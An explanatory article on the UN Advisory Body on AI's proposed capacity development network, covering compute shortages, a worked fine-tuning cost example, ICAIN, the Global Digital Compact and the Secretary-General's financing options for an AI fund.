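# The AI Capacity Development Network Proposed by the UN's Advisory Body on AI

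## The Advisory Body and the problem it set out to solve

The AI capacity development network is a proposed group of UN-affiliated centres that would share expertise, computing power and training data with people in countries short of all three. It is Recommendation 4 of *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which advised the Secretary-General. A related network formed in Geneva in July 2026 with UN support.

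### Who made the proposal

UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) in October 2023 and gave it twelve months to work out how countries might govern AI together. According to the United Nations, its 39 members came from 33 countries and were chosen from over 2,000 nominations. They worked in government, companies, universities and civil society groups. Carme Artigas, Spain's former secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired it.

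Members served in a personal capacity, so the officials and executives on the panel did not commit their governments or firms. They describe their report as a "majority consensus" and add that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This wording does not show how many of the 39 members favoured the capacity network, or with what reservations.

The report is therefore advice that binds no government and comes with no budget. Guterres backed all seven recommendations in his launch message (United Nations, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*), but he could only urge governments to act on them. The OECD (2025), in its catalogue of AI policies, says only that they "provided inspiration" for the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital technology that governments adopted the same month.

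The Advisory Body recommended:

1. An international scientific panel on AI, to report each year on what the technology can do and what risks it carries.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, among governments and other interested parties.
3. An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and technical standards and to find the gaps.
4. A capacity development network, to link centres that offer expertise, compute and training data.
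5. A global fund for AI, to collect money and gifts in kind and pass them on, partly through the network.
6. A global AI data framework, to set common principles for the supply and use of training data.
7. An AI office in the UN Secretariat, to support the other six.

The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to go further and propose a new international agency for AI. The members considered an agency but decided not to recommend one for the time being. They preferred a set of linked institutions with a small central office, and Recommendation 4, the capacity development network, has the same structure.

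### What poorer countries lack

The Advisory Body proposed the network because it had concluded that countries need talent, compute and data to benefit from AI, and that many have too little of each.

Even a government that buys an AI system off the shelf needs people who can tell what the system does well, where it fails and what could go wrong locally. The Advisory Body wanted that ability first of all in the public sector. It did not think every society needs large numbers of computer scientists building their own models.

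Compute is the processing power needed to train, adapt and run AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Training a large model from scratch can take thousands of GPUs weeks or months. The Advisory Body knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a three-month training run. Its members noted that the company would have paid many times less if it had owned the GPUs instead of renting them from a cloud provider.

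Fine-tuning is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. A developer trains an existing model further on new data to suit it to a particular language or task. A health ministry, for instance, might fine-tune a freely available model on its own clinical guidelines. Much of the hope for countries with little compute rests on fine-tuning, because they can start from a model that someone else has paid to train.

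People worry about misuse of data, such as breaches of privacy, and about missed uses, where useful records go unused. The Advisory Body rightly adds a third problem, missing data, where nobody has collected the records. In health care, about half of the leading data sets come from a dozen organisations, ten in North America, one in Europe and one in Asia. In agriculture, a useful model needs local data on soil, climate and farming practice, which in many places do not exist in usable form.

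The three shortages also compound one another. The members wrote that compute without talent and data "is of no value", and they wanted to tackle all three shortages at once. One of their proposed remedies, the sandbox, does this. A sandbox is a controlled setting for trying out an AI application before anyone relies on it. Financial and medical regulators in several countries already run them. A sandbox gives a small team machines and testing tools, and the team's members learn by using them.

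Building AI capacity first requires electricity and internet connections. The Advisory Body acknowledged this and endorsed calls for investment in both, but its recommendations leave that work to others.

The Advisory Body aimed to "put a floor under the AI divide", that is, to secure some minimum for countries that cannot get it by other means. Its members called it unrealistic to promise compute "that even the wealthiest countries and companies struggle to acquire". Their more modest examples include shared machines for training small and medium-sized models, perhaps to instruct farmers in their own language, and a place to fine-tune open models on local data. With this minimum, a country could understand AI, adapt it and join international projects. It could not build a rival to the leading systems, and the Advisory Body did not promise that it could.

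### How experts ranked the barriers

In August 2024, a few weeks before the report came out, the UN technology envoy's office surveyed experts on the Advisory Body's behalf. In one question, respondents rated how important various factors were, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important), in making it harder for lower-income countries than for richer ones to use AI for economic activity and development.

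| Rank | Barrier in lower-income countries | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poorer technological and communications infrastructure | 4.46 |
| 2 | Less access to compute | 4.44 |
| 3 | Less ability to train people to develop new models | 4.38 |
| 4 | Less ability to keep trained people from leaving | 4.37 |
| 5 | Less ability to train people to use existing models | 4.30 |
| 6 | More difficulty collecting new data | 4.28 |
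| 7 | Less ability to get at existing data sets | 4.17 |
| 8 | Less access to existing models | 3.93 |
| 9 | Less ability to combine scattered data | 3.91 |
| 10 | Lack of partnership among domestic actors | 3.86 |
| 11 | Lack of partnership with regional or international actors | 3.80 |
| 12 | Lack of effective domestic policy | 3.77 |
| 13 | Lack of international governance or standards | 3.71 |

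This is slightly awkward for the proposal. A network works by linking institutions, and the lack of international links came eleventh of thirteen.

Experts rated a lack of partnerships as a comparatively minor barrier, though its score of 3.80 is not far short of "important". This does not defeat the case for the network, because respondents were rating causes of difficulty, not remedies, and a partnership may well be how a country gets compute or teachers. The proposed centres were supposed to share the resources that ranked near the top of the table. But the ranking suggests that they would address more serious barriers by providing machines, trainers and data sets than by providing mainly contacts and meetings.

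Any such network would struggle to reduce two of the top four barriers. It would not lay cables or build power stations, and it might not stop trained people from leaving. The proposed fellowships at universities and technology companies could draw people abroad as easily as send them home with new skills.

The survey provides only limited evidence. The office invited over 1,000 people and 121 replied, of whom 78 reported specific knowledge of lower-income countries. Between 69 and 72 of them rated each barrier. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one point, an average of 70 ratings has a standard error of roughly 0.12. So the order of the top six barriers means very little, and the gap of 0.02 between infrastructure and compute is not good evidence that infrastructure matters more. The gap of 0.66 between infrastructure and international partnership is too wide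 to be explained by chance alone.

The bigger problem is how respondents were selected. The office built its invitation list from its own contacts and the Advisory Body's, and two other UN bodies helped to circulate the survey. Respondents chose to take part and vouched for their own expertise, so their answers can't be taken to represent experts in general, let alone the ministries and researchers who would use the network. My guess is that people close to the UN, if anything, favour international partnership, which makes their lukewarm rating of it a little more informative.

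The survey closed on 21 August, ten days before the Advisory Body's deadline for its final report, so the answers probably came too late to change the design much.

### Where the computers are

To show how scarce compute is, the Advisory Body claimed that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large AI models is in a developing country. In a footnote, the members cite the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, as a proxy, explaining that most supercomputing clusters have no GPUs and are of limited use for advanced AI.

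The claim is inconsistent with the June 2024 edition of the TOP500, which was current when the members were finishing their report. China had the machines ranked 13th and 16th, Brazil had the one ranked 56th, and Saudi Arabia had three in the top 100.

Much then depends on which countries count as developing, a term with no agreed definition. The World Bank classes Saudi Arabia as a high-income country, but much UN work treats it as a developing one. China and Brazil are harder to leave out. The World Bank classes both as middle-income, and the Advisory Body itself counts China among the low- and middle-income countries in a passage on who receives investment in AI for development.

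One could also exclude the two Chinese machines on the basis of the words "capable of training large AI models", since neither uses GPUs. The Brazilian machine would still count, because it runs on Nvidia A100s, GPUs that developers have widely used to train language models. It belongs to the oil company Petrobras. It would have been accurate, and nearly as striking, to say that very few of the top 100 were in developing countries and none was in Africa.

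The footnote's caveat also needs qualifying. It held for the 500 machines as a whole in 2024, but judging by the hardware descriptions, about two-thirds of the top 100 already had GPUs or similar accelerators. By November 2025, more than half of all 500 had them, and those machines supplied 86 per cent of the list's total performance, according to the trade publication The Next Platform (2025).

There are better reasons to distrust the ranking as a measure of AI compute. Owners decide whether to enter their machines, and China entered no new ones for several years. The ranking's test measures speed at high-precision arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses faster, less precise arithmetic. LineShine, the Chinese machine that took first place in June 2026, has no GPUs or other accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*.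 Experts told The Express Tribune (2026) that LineShine's win may reveal more about China's wish to look self-sufficient than about the country's position in AI.

With that warning, the list has changed a good deal since the Advisory Body used it. The top 100 of the June 2026 TOP500 includes seven machines in countries that most people would call developing:

| Country | Ranks, June 2024 | Ranks, June 2026 |
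|---|---|---|
| China | 13, 16 | 1, 27 |
| India | none | 32 |
| South Africa | none | 36 |
| Brazil | 56 | 37 |
| Vietnam | none | 53, 60 |

All the machines except the Chinese ones run on recent Nvidia GPUs, so the doubts about LineShine do not apply to them. The top of the November 2026 edition probably looks much the same, since TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the first ten places and only 27 new systems in the whole list, the fewest ever.

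Computing power remains extremely concentrated. In June 2025, according to the World Bank's *Compute*, high-income countries hosted 86 per cent of the 500 systems and 97 per cent of their capacity. The capacity figure is now out of date, because China's LineShine alone equals about a tenth of the list's total performance in late 2025, but only China's position has changed.

Counts of data centres that specialise in AI avoid the quirks of the supercomputer ranking, and they are bleaker. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, found almost no AI computing hubs in Africa and South America, at least five in India, and none in more than 150 countries. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* put the number of countries with AI data centres at 32. The two country counts are so consistent that they may come from the same research, so I would not treat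 them as independent confirmation.

TechRepublic also repeated a *New York Times* claim, already out of date, that Harvard's Kempner Institute alone had more computing power than all African-owned AI facilities combined. In the June 2026 TOP500, the Kempner's cluster ranks 112th, and the South African machine, which the African technology company Cassava runs in a Cape Town data centre, scores four times as high. But Cassava is a business, as are the owners of the Indian, Brazilian and Vietnamese machines. A university researcher in a country with no cluster can use these machines only if the owner donates time or someone else pays for it.

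## How the proposed network was meant to work

Recommendation 4 was meant to arrange such donations of computer time and to supply the teaching and data that make them useful. The Advisory Body gave the network three purposes. The network would connect existing AI centres and get them to work in compatible ways. It would train public officials to govern AI with human rights in mind. It would also offer trainers, compute and training data to researchers and social entrepreneurs who wanted to apply AI to a local problem of public interest.

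Researchers and entrepreneurs would get this help in four ways:

- **Compute protocols:** agreed procedures by which a team with little compute could use machines elsewhere to train, fine-tune and apply its models.
- **Sandboxes:** time in a sandbox to test a possible application.
- **Online courses:** teaching for university students, young researchers, social entrepreneurs and officials.
- **Fellowships:** periods at a university or technology company for promising individuals.

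The members also wanted to train people in two fields together, such as public health and AI.

Ideally, each region would have at least one or two nodes. The members did not define "region". If they meant the UN's five regional groups, the minimum would be five to ten nodes, and Africa's 54 countries would share only one or two of them. A university or company could join through the nearest node, or through an international organisation that supports the network. Nodes could also specialise. One might lead on a branch of training while another hosted a sandbox or a computing cluster.

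The small UN AI office proposed in Recommendation 7 would handle strategy, partnerships and the affiliation of nodes. It could also match teams that need computer time with centres that have some to spare, without owning any machines itself. The Advisory Body left most of the rules to this office, whose suggested first-year tasks include defining the network's governance structure and "operational mechanisms". Many of the gaps in the design are therefore deliberate, but they mean the office would have had to settle the hardest questions after governments had agreed to the idea.

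### Why the members did not want one big centre

The Advisory Body spoke of a "distributed-CERN". CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets physicists from many countries use machines that few of those countries could build alone. The members wanted the same kind of shared access without a single site. They saw the network as a catalyst for national and regional centres "and not as a concentrator of hardware, talent and data".

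This was partly for political reasons, as the members had found little support among governments for an expensive new organisation. One large centre might also draw skilled people away from the countries it was supposed to help, and the host country would have some control over everyone else's access.

The comparison with CERN is weaker on funding. CERN's member states must contribute every year, whereas the network would have relied partly on a fund of voluntary donations.

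The comparison with CERN is also weaker on computing. CERN spreads its data processing over centres in more than 40 countries, but particle collisions are easy to share out because a computer can analyse each one separately. Training one model on scattered machines is much harder, since the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the same set of numbers.

### A farming model, step by step

Suppose four researchers at a university in Malawi want to build a service that answers farmers' questions in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. The Advisory Body gives a similar example of a small model for farmers.

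The team would first approach the nearest node. As a group of researchers with a local problem of public interest, the team would probably qualify, but nobody has defined public interest, so it is unclear whether a seed company that wanted to build the same service and charge for it would qualify too. The university team might also have to wait, because the members suggested that the AI office begin with public officials and social entrepreneurs.

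The network would then supply online courses, perhaps a trainer, and perhaps a fellowship for one of the four. The members did not say how long a fellowship would last, who would pay the fellow's salary or whether the fellow would have to return to Malawi.

Next, the team needs farmers' real questions, with answers that an agronomist has checked for local soils and seasons. The network could help prepare and store this material, and the fund could pay for data sets that no company has a reason to produce. But recordings of farmers may contain names, phone numbers and details of debts. If the recordings leak from a machine in another country, it is unclear whether the university, the node or the machine's owner is responsible, or under whose law. The Advisory Body favoured data trusts, in which trustees control access on behalf of the people who supplied the data, but left the details to the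 separate data framework in Recommendation 6.

With its data ready, the team can fine-tune an open model, and this takes much less compute than one might expect. Say the model has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the team has 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), which it runs through the model three times. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

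6 × 8 billion × 30 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations

An Nvidia A100 running at 125 trillion operations a second, 40 per cent of its maximum, would finish in a little over three hours. If the model starts with hardly any Chichewa, the team might first train it on a billion tokens of general text, which would take the same GPU about four and a half days.

Memory is a tighter limit than time. The usual method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter, or 128 gigabytes in all, and an A100 has at most 80. The team could use two GPUs, or train a small set of added parameters and keep the original ones fixed.

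Assuming a GPU rents for $2 an hour, the longer job costs a little over $200. Failed attempts would multiply the bill, but it would probably stay in the hundreds or low thousands of dollars, compared with $70 million for the training run the Advisory Body cited. So the network would not save this team much in computing costs. It might help more by providing an account the university can open, billing in local currency, and an engineer who has done the job before.

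The Advisory Body did not say who would go first when several teams wanted the same machine. It suggested "reasonable usage fees" towards maintenance and running costs, but did not say who would set them or whether a poor university could have them waived.

A sandbox would then let the team test the model before any farmer relies on it. Agronomists who speak Chichewa could check whether it gives correct pesticide doses and indicates when it can't give a reliable answer. The members sensibly wanted risk assessment and safety testing built into the training. But unlike a financial regulator that runs a sandbox, a node would have no power to forbid a product in Malawi. Nobody has said who could stop a bad model from going into use, or who would compensate a farmer who lost a crop by following its advice.

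Finally, someone has to run the service every day for years. The compute protocols cover "applying" models as well as training them, but a farmer who asks about a sick goat can't wait for a slot on a supercomputer. The service needs either a small machine that is always on or a cloud contract, and a permanent budget for it. This is the most predictable cost in the example, but the design doesn't clearly provide for it.

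### Sharing computer time

The argument for time-sharing is that computing power goes to waste. Owners build supercomputers for peak use, so some capacity lies idle at other times, and the chips go out of date whether or not anyone uses them. The Advisory Body proposed to link these machines and lend out their spare hours. It did not estimate how many spare hours there are. Many public supercomputers have little time to lend because their own scientists wait in long queues.

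Its members acknowledged that different machines are hard to combine. Software written for Nvidia's chips often needs changes before it will run on AMD's, so a team that moves between nodes may spend days on adjustments. Joining two machines for a single job is harder still, because ordinary training exchanges, at every step, about as much data as a full copy of the model, and a step may last only seconds. A copy of the Malawian team's model is about 16 gigabytes, which takes about two minutes to send at one gigabit per second. Some methods exchange less, and the members listed linking different hardware as a research topic for the nodes. Until that research succeeds, the network would do better to run each job on a single machine.

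Scheduling is easier to manage. A weather service must have its computer when a forecast is due, and the members accepted that such work comes first. A training job can stop when the owner needs the machine and resume later, as long as it saves its progress regularly, but a live advice service can't be interrupted this way.

The most serious difficulty is that many of the idle machines may lack GPUs. The Advisory Body itself warned that most supercomputing clusters lack them, which would make their spare hours of limited use to the network. These clusters could still clean data or run weather models, and the problem has shrunk since 2024 as more large machines have acquired accelerators. But the Advisory Body cited the shortage of suitable machines as a reason for the network while also counting on spare time on mostly unsuitable machines.

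### The Swiss starting point

The members named one initiative, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), that could provide the network's "initial critical mass". Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Supercomputers help reduce inequality* describes its launch by the Swiss foreign ministry and the university ETH Zurich, which presented it at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The other founders include Data Science Africa and several European research and computing institutions. They brought in two of the world's most powerful supercomputers, Alps in Switzerland and LUMI in Finland. According to an announcement from LUMI, the founders would finish setting up ICAIN by 2025.

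Alps and LUMI both have plenty of GPUs, so ICAIN avoids the problem of unsuitable chips. But Alps uses Nvidia GPUs and LUMI uses AMD ones, so a team that wanted to use both machines would immediately face the software problem.

ICAIN began operating in 2024 with pilot projects, including one on weather prediction, according to *The International Computation and AI Network*, a page from CSC, the Finnish computing centre that hosts LUMI. It is unclear how many outside teams have used the machines since then, or whether the pilots have led to a regular service. Owners of leading supercomputers have signed up to the idea, but figures on users and computing hours would be needed to establish whether ICAIN has become the critical mass the Advisory Body hoped for.

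A scheme outside ICAIN offers better evidence that shared compute can work. The AI Hub for Sustainable Development, backed by the G7 group of rich democracies, opened in Rome in June 2025. Its first intake includes 130 African startups that have used GPUs on Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, according to UNDP's *Africa's AI Builders Go Global*. Readers cannot tell from this count how much GPU time each startup got or what it built. These users are businesses, while Recommendation 4 refers to researchers and social entrepreneurs.

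### Two other designs

UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, proposed something similar a few months after the Advisory Body but divided the work differently. Its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* recommends a global hub to build skills, help technology move between countries and coordinate technical assistance. It also suggests a separate shared facility for AI infrastructure, perhaps modelled on CERN, so the hub would not depend on finding spare supercomputer time.

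UNCTAD models the hub on the Climate Technology Centre and Network, which governments created under the UN climate convention. A developing country sends the centre a request through a national contact office, and the centre finds an organisation in its network to do the work. This procedure would settle who may ask for help, which the Advisory Body left open. It would also make it harder for the Malawian researchers to get help, because they would first have to persuade their government to submit a request.

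The climate centre has relied heavily on voluntary contributions and has repeatedly struggled to raise enough funds. That should worry supporters of an AI version, which would need more money. The climate centre mostly arranges expert advice, while an AI centre that also provided GPUs would have to pay for electricity, repairs and replacements.

A newer proposal deals directly with hardware. On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. The summit's Call to Action also urged these groups to invest more in AI capacity in the global South.

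If the pools consist of new machines bought for the purpose, they would avoid several of the problems with idle supercomputers. They would have the right chips, they could all be of one kind, and no weather service would have first claim on them. But someone would have to buy them, choose the host country and replace them every few years. A regional pool would also concentrate computing more than the Advisory Body wanted, though much less than the present market does. The call to invest does not commit anyone to provide money, and participants left open the same questions as Recommendation 4 about who pays and who goes first.

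### What has changed since 2024

When the Advisory Body wrote its report, compute was one of the biggest barriers to entry, and the Body expected it to remain "formidable" for the foreseeable future. Compute is still a formidable barrier for anyone who wants to train a leading model, but it is less of one for teams like the one in Malawi, which only have to adapt an open model. Open models are also far better in 2026 than they were in 2024.

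However, the largest open models are expensive to run. Kimi K2, a Chinese open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would take thirteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. A university without a cluster would have to rent that capacity or use a smaller model. For such users, the shortage of compute has partly shifted from training models to running them.

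In November 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly had set up the year before along the lines of Recommendation 1, published a brief on capacity-building. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's finding that countries can adapt language models at modest cost using open models, rented compute and well-prepared local data. The panel also found that data and their governance have the highest reuse value but currently attract the least investment. These findings support the part of Recommendation 4 on training data and weaken the case for centring the network on supercomputers.

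Language remains a large obstacle, even with cheap models. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, reports large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. Users can also get around a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The panel proposes that countries build test sets with native speakers, which requires time and skilled people but hardly any compute. A node that paid Chichewa speakers to write and mark a thousand test questions would help later teams working in the language.

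Many of the intended users also lack internet access. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that about two billion people, 24 per cent of the world's population, were still offline in 2026. Between April and June, 28.8 per cent of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 16.2 per cent in the global South. A farmer without a connection needs a model that runs on a phone, or an adviser in town who can consult a model for them.

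Some governments can get language tools without a network. Boechat reports that in September 2026 Morocco's digital ministry and the French company Mistral AI announced two tools that recognise Arabic dialects, including Moroccan Darija. Companies have less reason to make such deals for languages whose speakers are fewer or poorer, so the case for publicly funded data is strongest for those languages.

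### Criticisms

Critics have mostly focused on the UN's wider plans for AI or on national AI spending, but some of their arguments also apply to the network.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that the scientific panel's work is political, because it covers how states should build compute, attract private investment and develop talent. A commitment to balanced evidence does not make those questions less political. The same is true of Recommendation 4. Deciding which projects are in the public interest, or which team gets the GPUs first, is a political choice, and the Advisory Body's members would have given much of that power to a small office in the UN Secretariat.

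The Advisory Body wanted governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies on the board of the fund that would help pay for the network, but it proposed no equivalent board for the network itself.

The article's title also accuses the UN of entrenching the concentration of AI. The Advisory Body's members hoped for the reverse, arguing that wider access to computing and testing would reduce the power of a handful of technology companies. The effect depends on where the compute comes from. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control over two-thirds of the global cloud market, according to UNCTAD, and cloud credits donated by any of them could leave a team reliant on the donor when the credits run out. Time on a public supercomputer carries less of this risk, which is a good argument for the Advisory Body's approach even where renting is cheap.

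Another objection is that indebted governments have little room in their budgets for expensive AI industrial policies. Grigorian (2026) argues this in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* and recommends that they improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use AI. Supporters of the network can reply that sharing machines avoids such spending, and that the Advisory Body never proposed a national cluster for every country. But if Grigorian is right, the most valuable part of Recommendation 4 may be the training of public officials, which doesn't require supercomputers.

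## The Global Digital Compact and the fund

Recommendation 4 provided no money for the network's activities, such as training public officials. The Advisory Body left that to Recommendation 5, the global fund for AI, which would help pay for the network and other projects. Governments, companies and foundations could give the fund money or in-kind contributions, such as computing time or trainers.

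The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted the fund to pay for shared computing, sandboxes and testing tools, safety and governance tools that work in any country, data sets, and a library of models. Countries could share most of these. Teams in Malawi and Bolivia, for example, could use the same testing tools, so the money would go further than if each country bought its own.

The fund would also monitor results independently, which makes sense because a centre that receives money has an interest in reporting that it spent it well. But the fund would have chosen the projects, so it would partly be evaluating its own decisions.

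The members hoped that rival countries would develop "habits of cooperation" and common templates for governing data and models by working together. They did not specify an amount of money, but they thought a "relatively modest fund" could provide the basic shared computing they had in mind.

### What governments agreed

On 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its report, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to resolution 79/1. Paragraph 63, reproduced on the UN's progress page *Objective 5.9*, covers funding for AI capacity-building. In it, governments stressed the need for more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", and asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the Advisory Body's fund into account and complemented existing UN funds.

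Governments mentioned the fund but did not agree to create it. They asked for a list of options, none of which could involve compulsory payments.

Governments did not name the capacity development network anywhere in the Compact, including paragraph 63. They promised partnerships on training and on access to open models, training data and compute, and said they would use existing UN and other bodies to build high-performance computing skills. These promises cover much of what the network was supposed to do but don't require a network. Governments were much more definite about the Advisory Body's first two recommendations, committing to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly set up both in 2025.

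The Compact is a political agreement, not a treaty, so a government that ignores it breaks no international law and owes no money. But the Assembly can instruct the UN Secretariat, so the request for a list of options was the firmest part of paragraph 63. The UN's progress page marks the task "Completed" because Guterres delivered the list.

### Five tiers of countries

Guterres delivered the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025, "the financing report") in July 2025. The report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, because a country's tier affects who might be willing to finance it.

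| Tier | Typical situation | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI nascent | Unreliable power and internet, few experts, usually no national AI strategy | Own budget, aid, philanthropy |
| 1: AI experimenters | Basic computing in universities or government, first pilot projects | Own budget, aid, philanthropy |
| 2: AI ready | A national data centre or cluster, some start-ups | Philanthropy mixed with development bank and public-private finance |
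| 3: AI-enabled | AI in wide use, national computing platforms, advanced cloud services | The same mix, with more private money |
| 4: AI developers | Trains large models of its own | Private investors and lenders |

The financing report contains no numerical thresholds for the tiers and no list of the countries in each. Drawing up that list would be contentious, because a country's tier would affect its claim to grants.

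To leave tier 0, a country needs what Guterres called a minimum irreducible AI capacity. This means just enough skills, compute, data and models, together with a national AI strategy and some international collaboration, to begin using AI on its own terms. In practice, the country would also set up a national AI centre, keep a little computing equipment at home and rent the rest from the cloud. The government could then try out AI in public services, write better-informed laws and contribute usefully to international talks. Many countries would start from nearly nothing. In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, compared with 59 per cent of all UN members.

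Guterres expected this minimum to be about the same size everywhere at first. That is plausible for a strategy, a small expert team and a few servers, but less so for training, since Ethiopia has over 100 million people and Tuvalu about 10,000.

### What $3 billion would buy

Guterres suggested that the fund begin with $1 billion to $3 billion to help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years, and perhaps help some reach tier 2. He did not say how many countries the group would include.

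The UN classes 92 members as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked and developing, or small developing islands. Split equally among them, $1 billion is about $11 million each, and $3 billion is about $33 million. These shares are simple division rather than UN figures, and they don't deduct administrative costs. Actual shares could be larger, because the 92 include countries such as Singapore and Kazakhstan that are well past tier 0.

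Suppose a country received $11 million for four years. Ten servers with eight GPUs each, at $300,000 a server, would cost $3 million. Forty staff at $40,000 a year would cost $6.4 million. Electricity for the servers might take $500,000 of the remaining $1.6 million, and the rest would have to pay for data, courses and repairs. This would fund a respectable national AI centre, and is far more than the Malawian farming project would need. Others would again have to provide the electricity supply and internet connections.

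Guterres wanted the fund to pay out quickly, meet its goals and close, but by the fifth year the servers would be ageing and the staff would still need salaries. He expected tier 1 countries to find it easier to get development finance, but he also wrote that private money is extremely hard to attract in both tier 0 and tier 1. A country that had just reached tier 1 would therefore still depend on its own budget, aid or development bank loans.

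The spending plan also departs from Recommendation 5. The Advisory Body mostly wanted shared resources that developers from many countries could use, with some of the money passing through the network. Guterres's fund would mainly give grants to help individual countries build their own capacity, and his description of it does not include sending money through the network. Instead, he gave a network of centres a role in handling in-kind contributions. Countries would have more control over their share but lose some of the savings from buying resources once and sharing them.

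### Who would decide

An administrative agent would hold the money. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including recipients' representatives, would guide operations, and independent technical panels would assess proposed investments. Smaller donors and civil society groups would give their views through an advisory group. The Advisory Body had wanted civil society on the fund's board, so this arrangement seems to give it less influence.

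Guterres wanted the fund to publish its contributions and decisions, commission independent evaluations and report every year on whether AI capacity had improved. But he proposed reporting finances only "in the aggregate". The public could then see who contributed and which projects were funded, but perhaps not how much each project spent, which they would need to know to judge whether it was good value for money.

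### Ways to raise the money

Governments and foundations would provide the core of the fund through ordinary donations. Guterres added several less usual ideas.

**A contribution on technology transactions.** A group of large technology platforms would voluntarily contribute 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of "relevant technology transactions", a phrase he left undefined. Raising $1 billion would require $2 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $10 trillion at the lower one. (The financing report doesn't include these calculations either.) Amazon, Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of roughly $2 trillion in 2025. If all five joined and counted all their revenue as relevant transactions, they would raise about $1 billion a year at the higher rate and $200 million at the lower one.

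The precedent is the charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. The charge has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006, or about $130 million a year. At that pace the AI fund would need nearly eight years to reach $1 billion and 23 years to reach $3 billion. The comparison also makes the proposal look more promising than it is, because the airline charge is a tax in countries such as France, while contributions to the AI fund would be voluntary. A voluntary campaign called MassiveGood began in 2010 and invited travellers to add a small donation for Unitaid's work when they booked. It raised little and closed in 2011. A few large companies may be easier to persuade than millions of travellers, but the fund would lose a lot of money whenever one of them stopped contributing.

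Donor governments have used bonds to speed up spending by Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. They sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sells investors bonds backed by these pledges. Gavi gets the proceeds immediately, and the donors' later payments repay the bondholders. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years.

Bonds let the fund spend future pledges now, but they do not add to the total. If donors pledge $100 million a year for ten years and investors want 4 per cent interest, the fund can raise about $811 million today, and donors will pay $1 billion over the decade. The extra cost is worthwhile for vaccines, because a child vaccinated this year may be protected for life. It is harder to justify for GPUs, which might be obsolete after five years while donors are still paying for them in year ten. Guterres thought bonds were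 particularly suited to data centres. They would suit the buildings and power connections better than the chips, and would perhaps suit teacher training best.

Creditors could offer debt swaps, cancelling part of a country's debt if the country spent an equivalent amount on AI. A swap frees money only if the country would otherwise have repaid the debt, and it commits the savings to AI when the government might prefer to hire nurses. Development banks could also lend alongside the fund, but recipients would have to repay the loans.

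Guterres also suggested small donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, and investment in local AI companies with grants absorbing some of the risk. He conceded that such investment would probably work only after a country had its minimum capacity.

His main model for paying the money out was the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. National committees design the programmes, independent experts review them, and later payments depend on meeting targets. This works tolerably well for disease because clinics can count the patients they treat, but AI capacity is harder to measure. If a payment depended on having a national AI strategy, a government could qualify by hiring a consultant to write one. The financing report notes that many countries with strategies have no clear plan for carrying them out.

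### Matching gifts to needs

Guterres proposed two further services, which would be open to countries in higher tiers as well.

A matching service would connect in-kind contributions with countries that want them. A ministry might ask for computing credits or a course for its staff, and the service would look for a company or university willing to supply them. Gifts would go only to countries that requested them and would have to fit the recipient's national AI strategy. These conditions are a sensible safeguard against donors giving away whatever they have to spare, but many tier 0 countries have no strategy to check a gift against.

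Guterres envisaged companies making some of these contributions at reduced prices, or at cost, and gaining access to new markets and a supply of skilled recruits in return. A country might still benefit from such a deal, but should treat it as a commercial arrangement, not a gift.

In-kind contributions are also difficult to value. Suppose a cloud company donates $1 million of credits at its list price of $4 per GPU-hour, when other suppliers charge $2. The country gets 250,000 hours that it could have bought elsewhere for $500,000. The fund would need a rule for valuing credits before it counted them towards any target, and Guterres did not suggest one.

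The evidence for in-kind help is mixed. In one case study, a training programme run by Germany's development agency, over 87 per cent of graduates reportedly "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This figure is hard to interpret because an individual official does not implement a national strategy, and the case study omits the number of graduates. UK Biobank is a stronger example of the value of sharing, as its health data have served 30,000 researchers around the world, but somebody first had to pay to collect the data.

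The second service is a coordination platform for funders, which would hold no money. Major donors would meet every quarter to compare plans, agree on common ways to measure results and look for projects to finance together. This would probably be the easiest proposal in the financing report to start, and it would be useful even without the fund.

### Objections from donors

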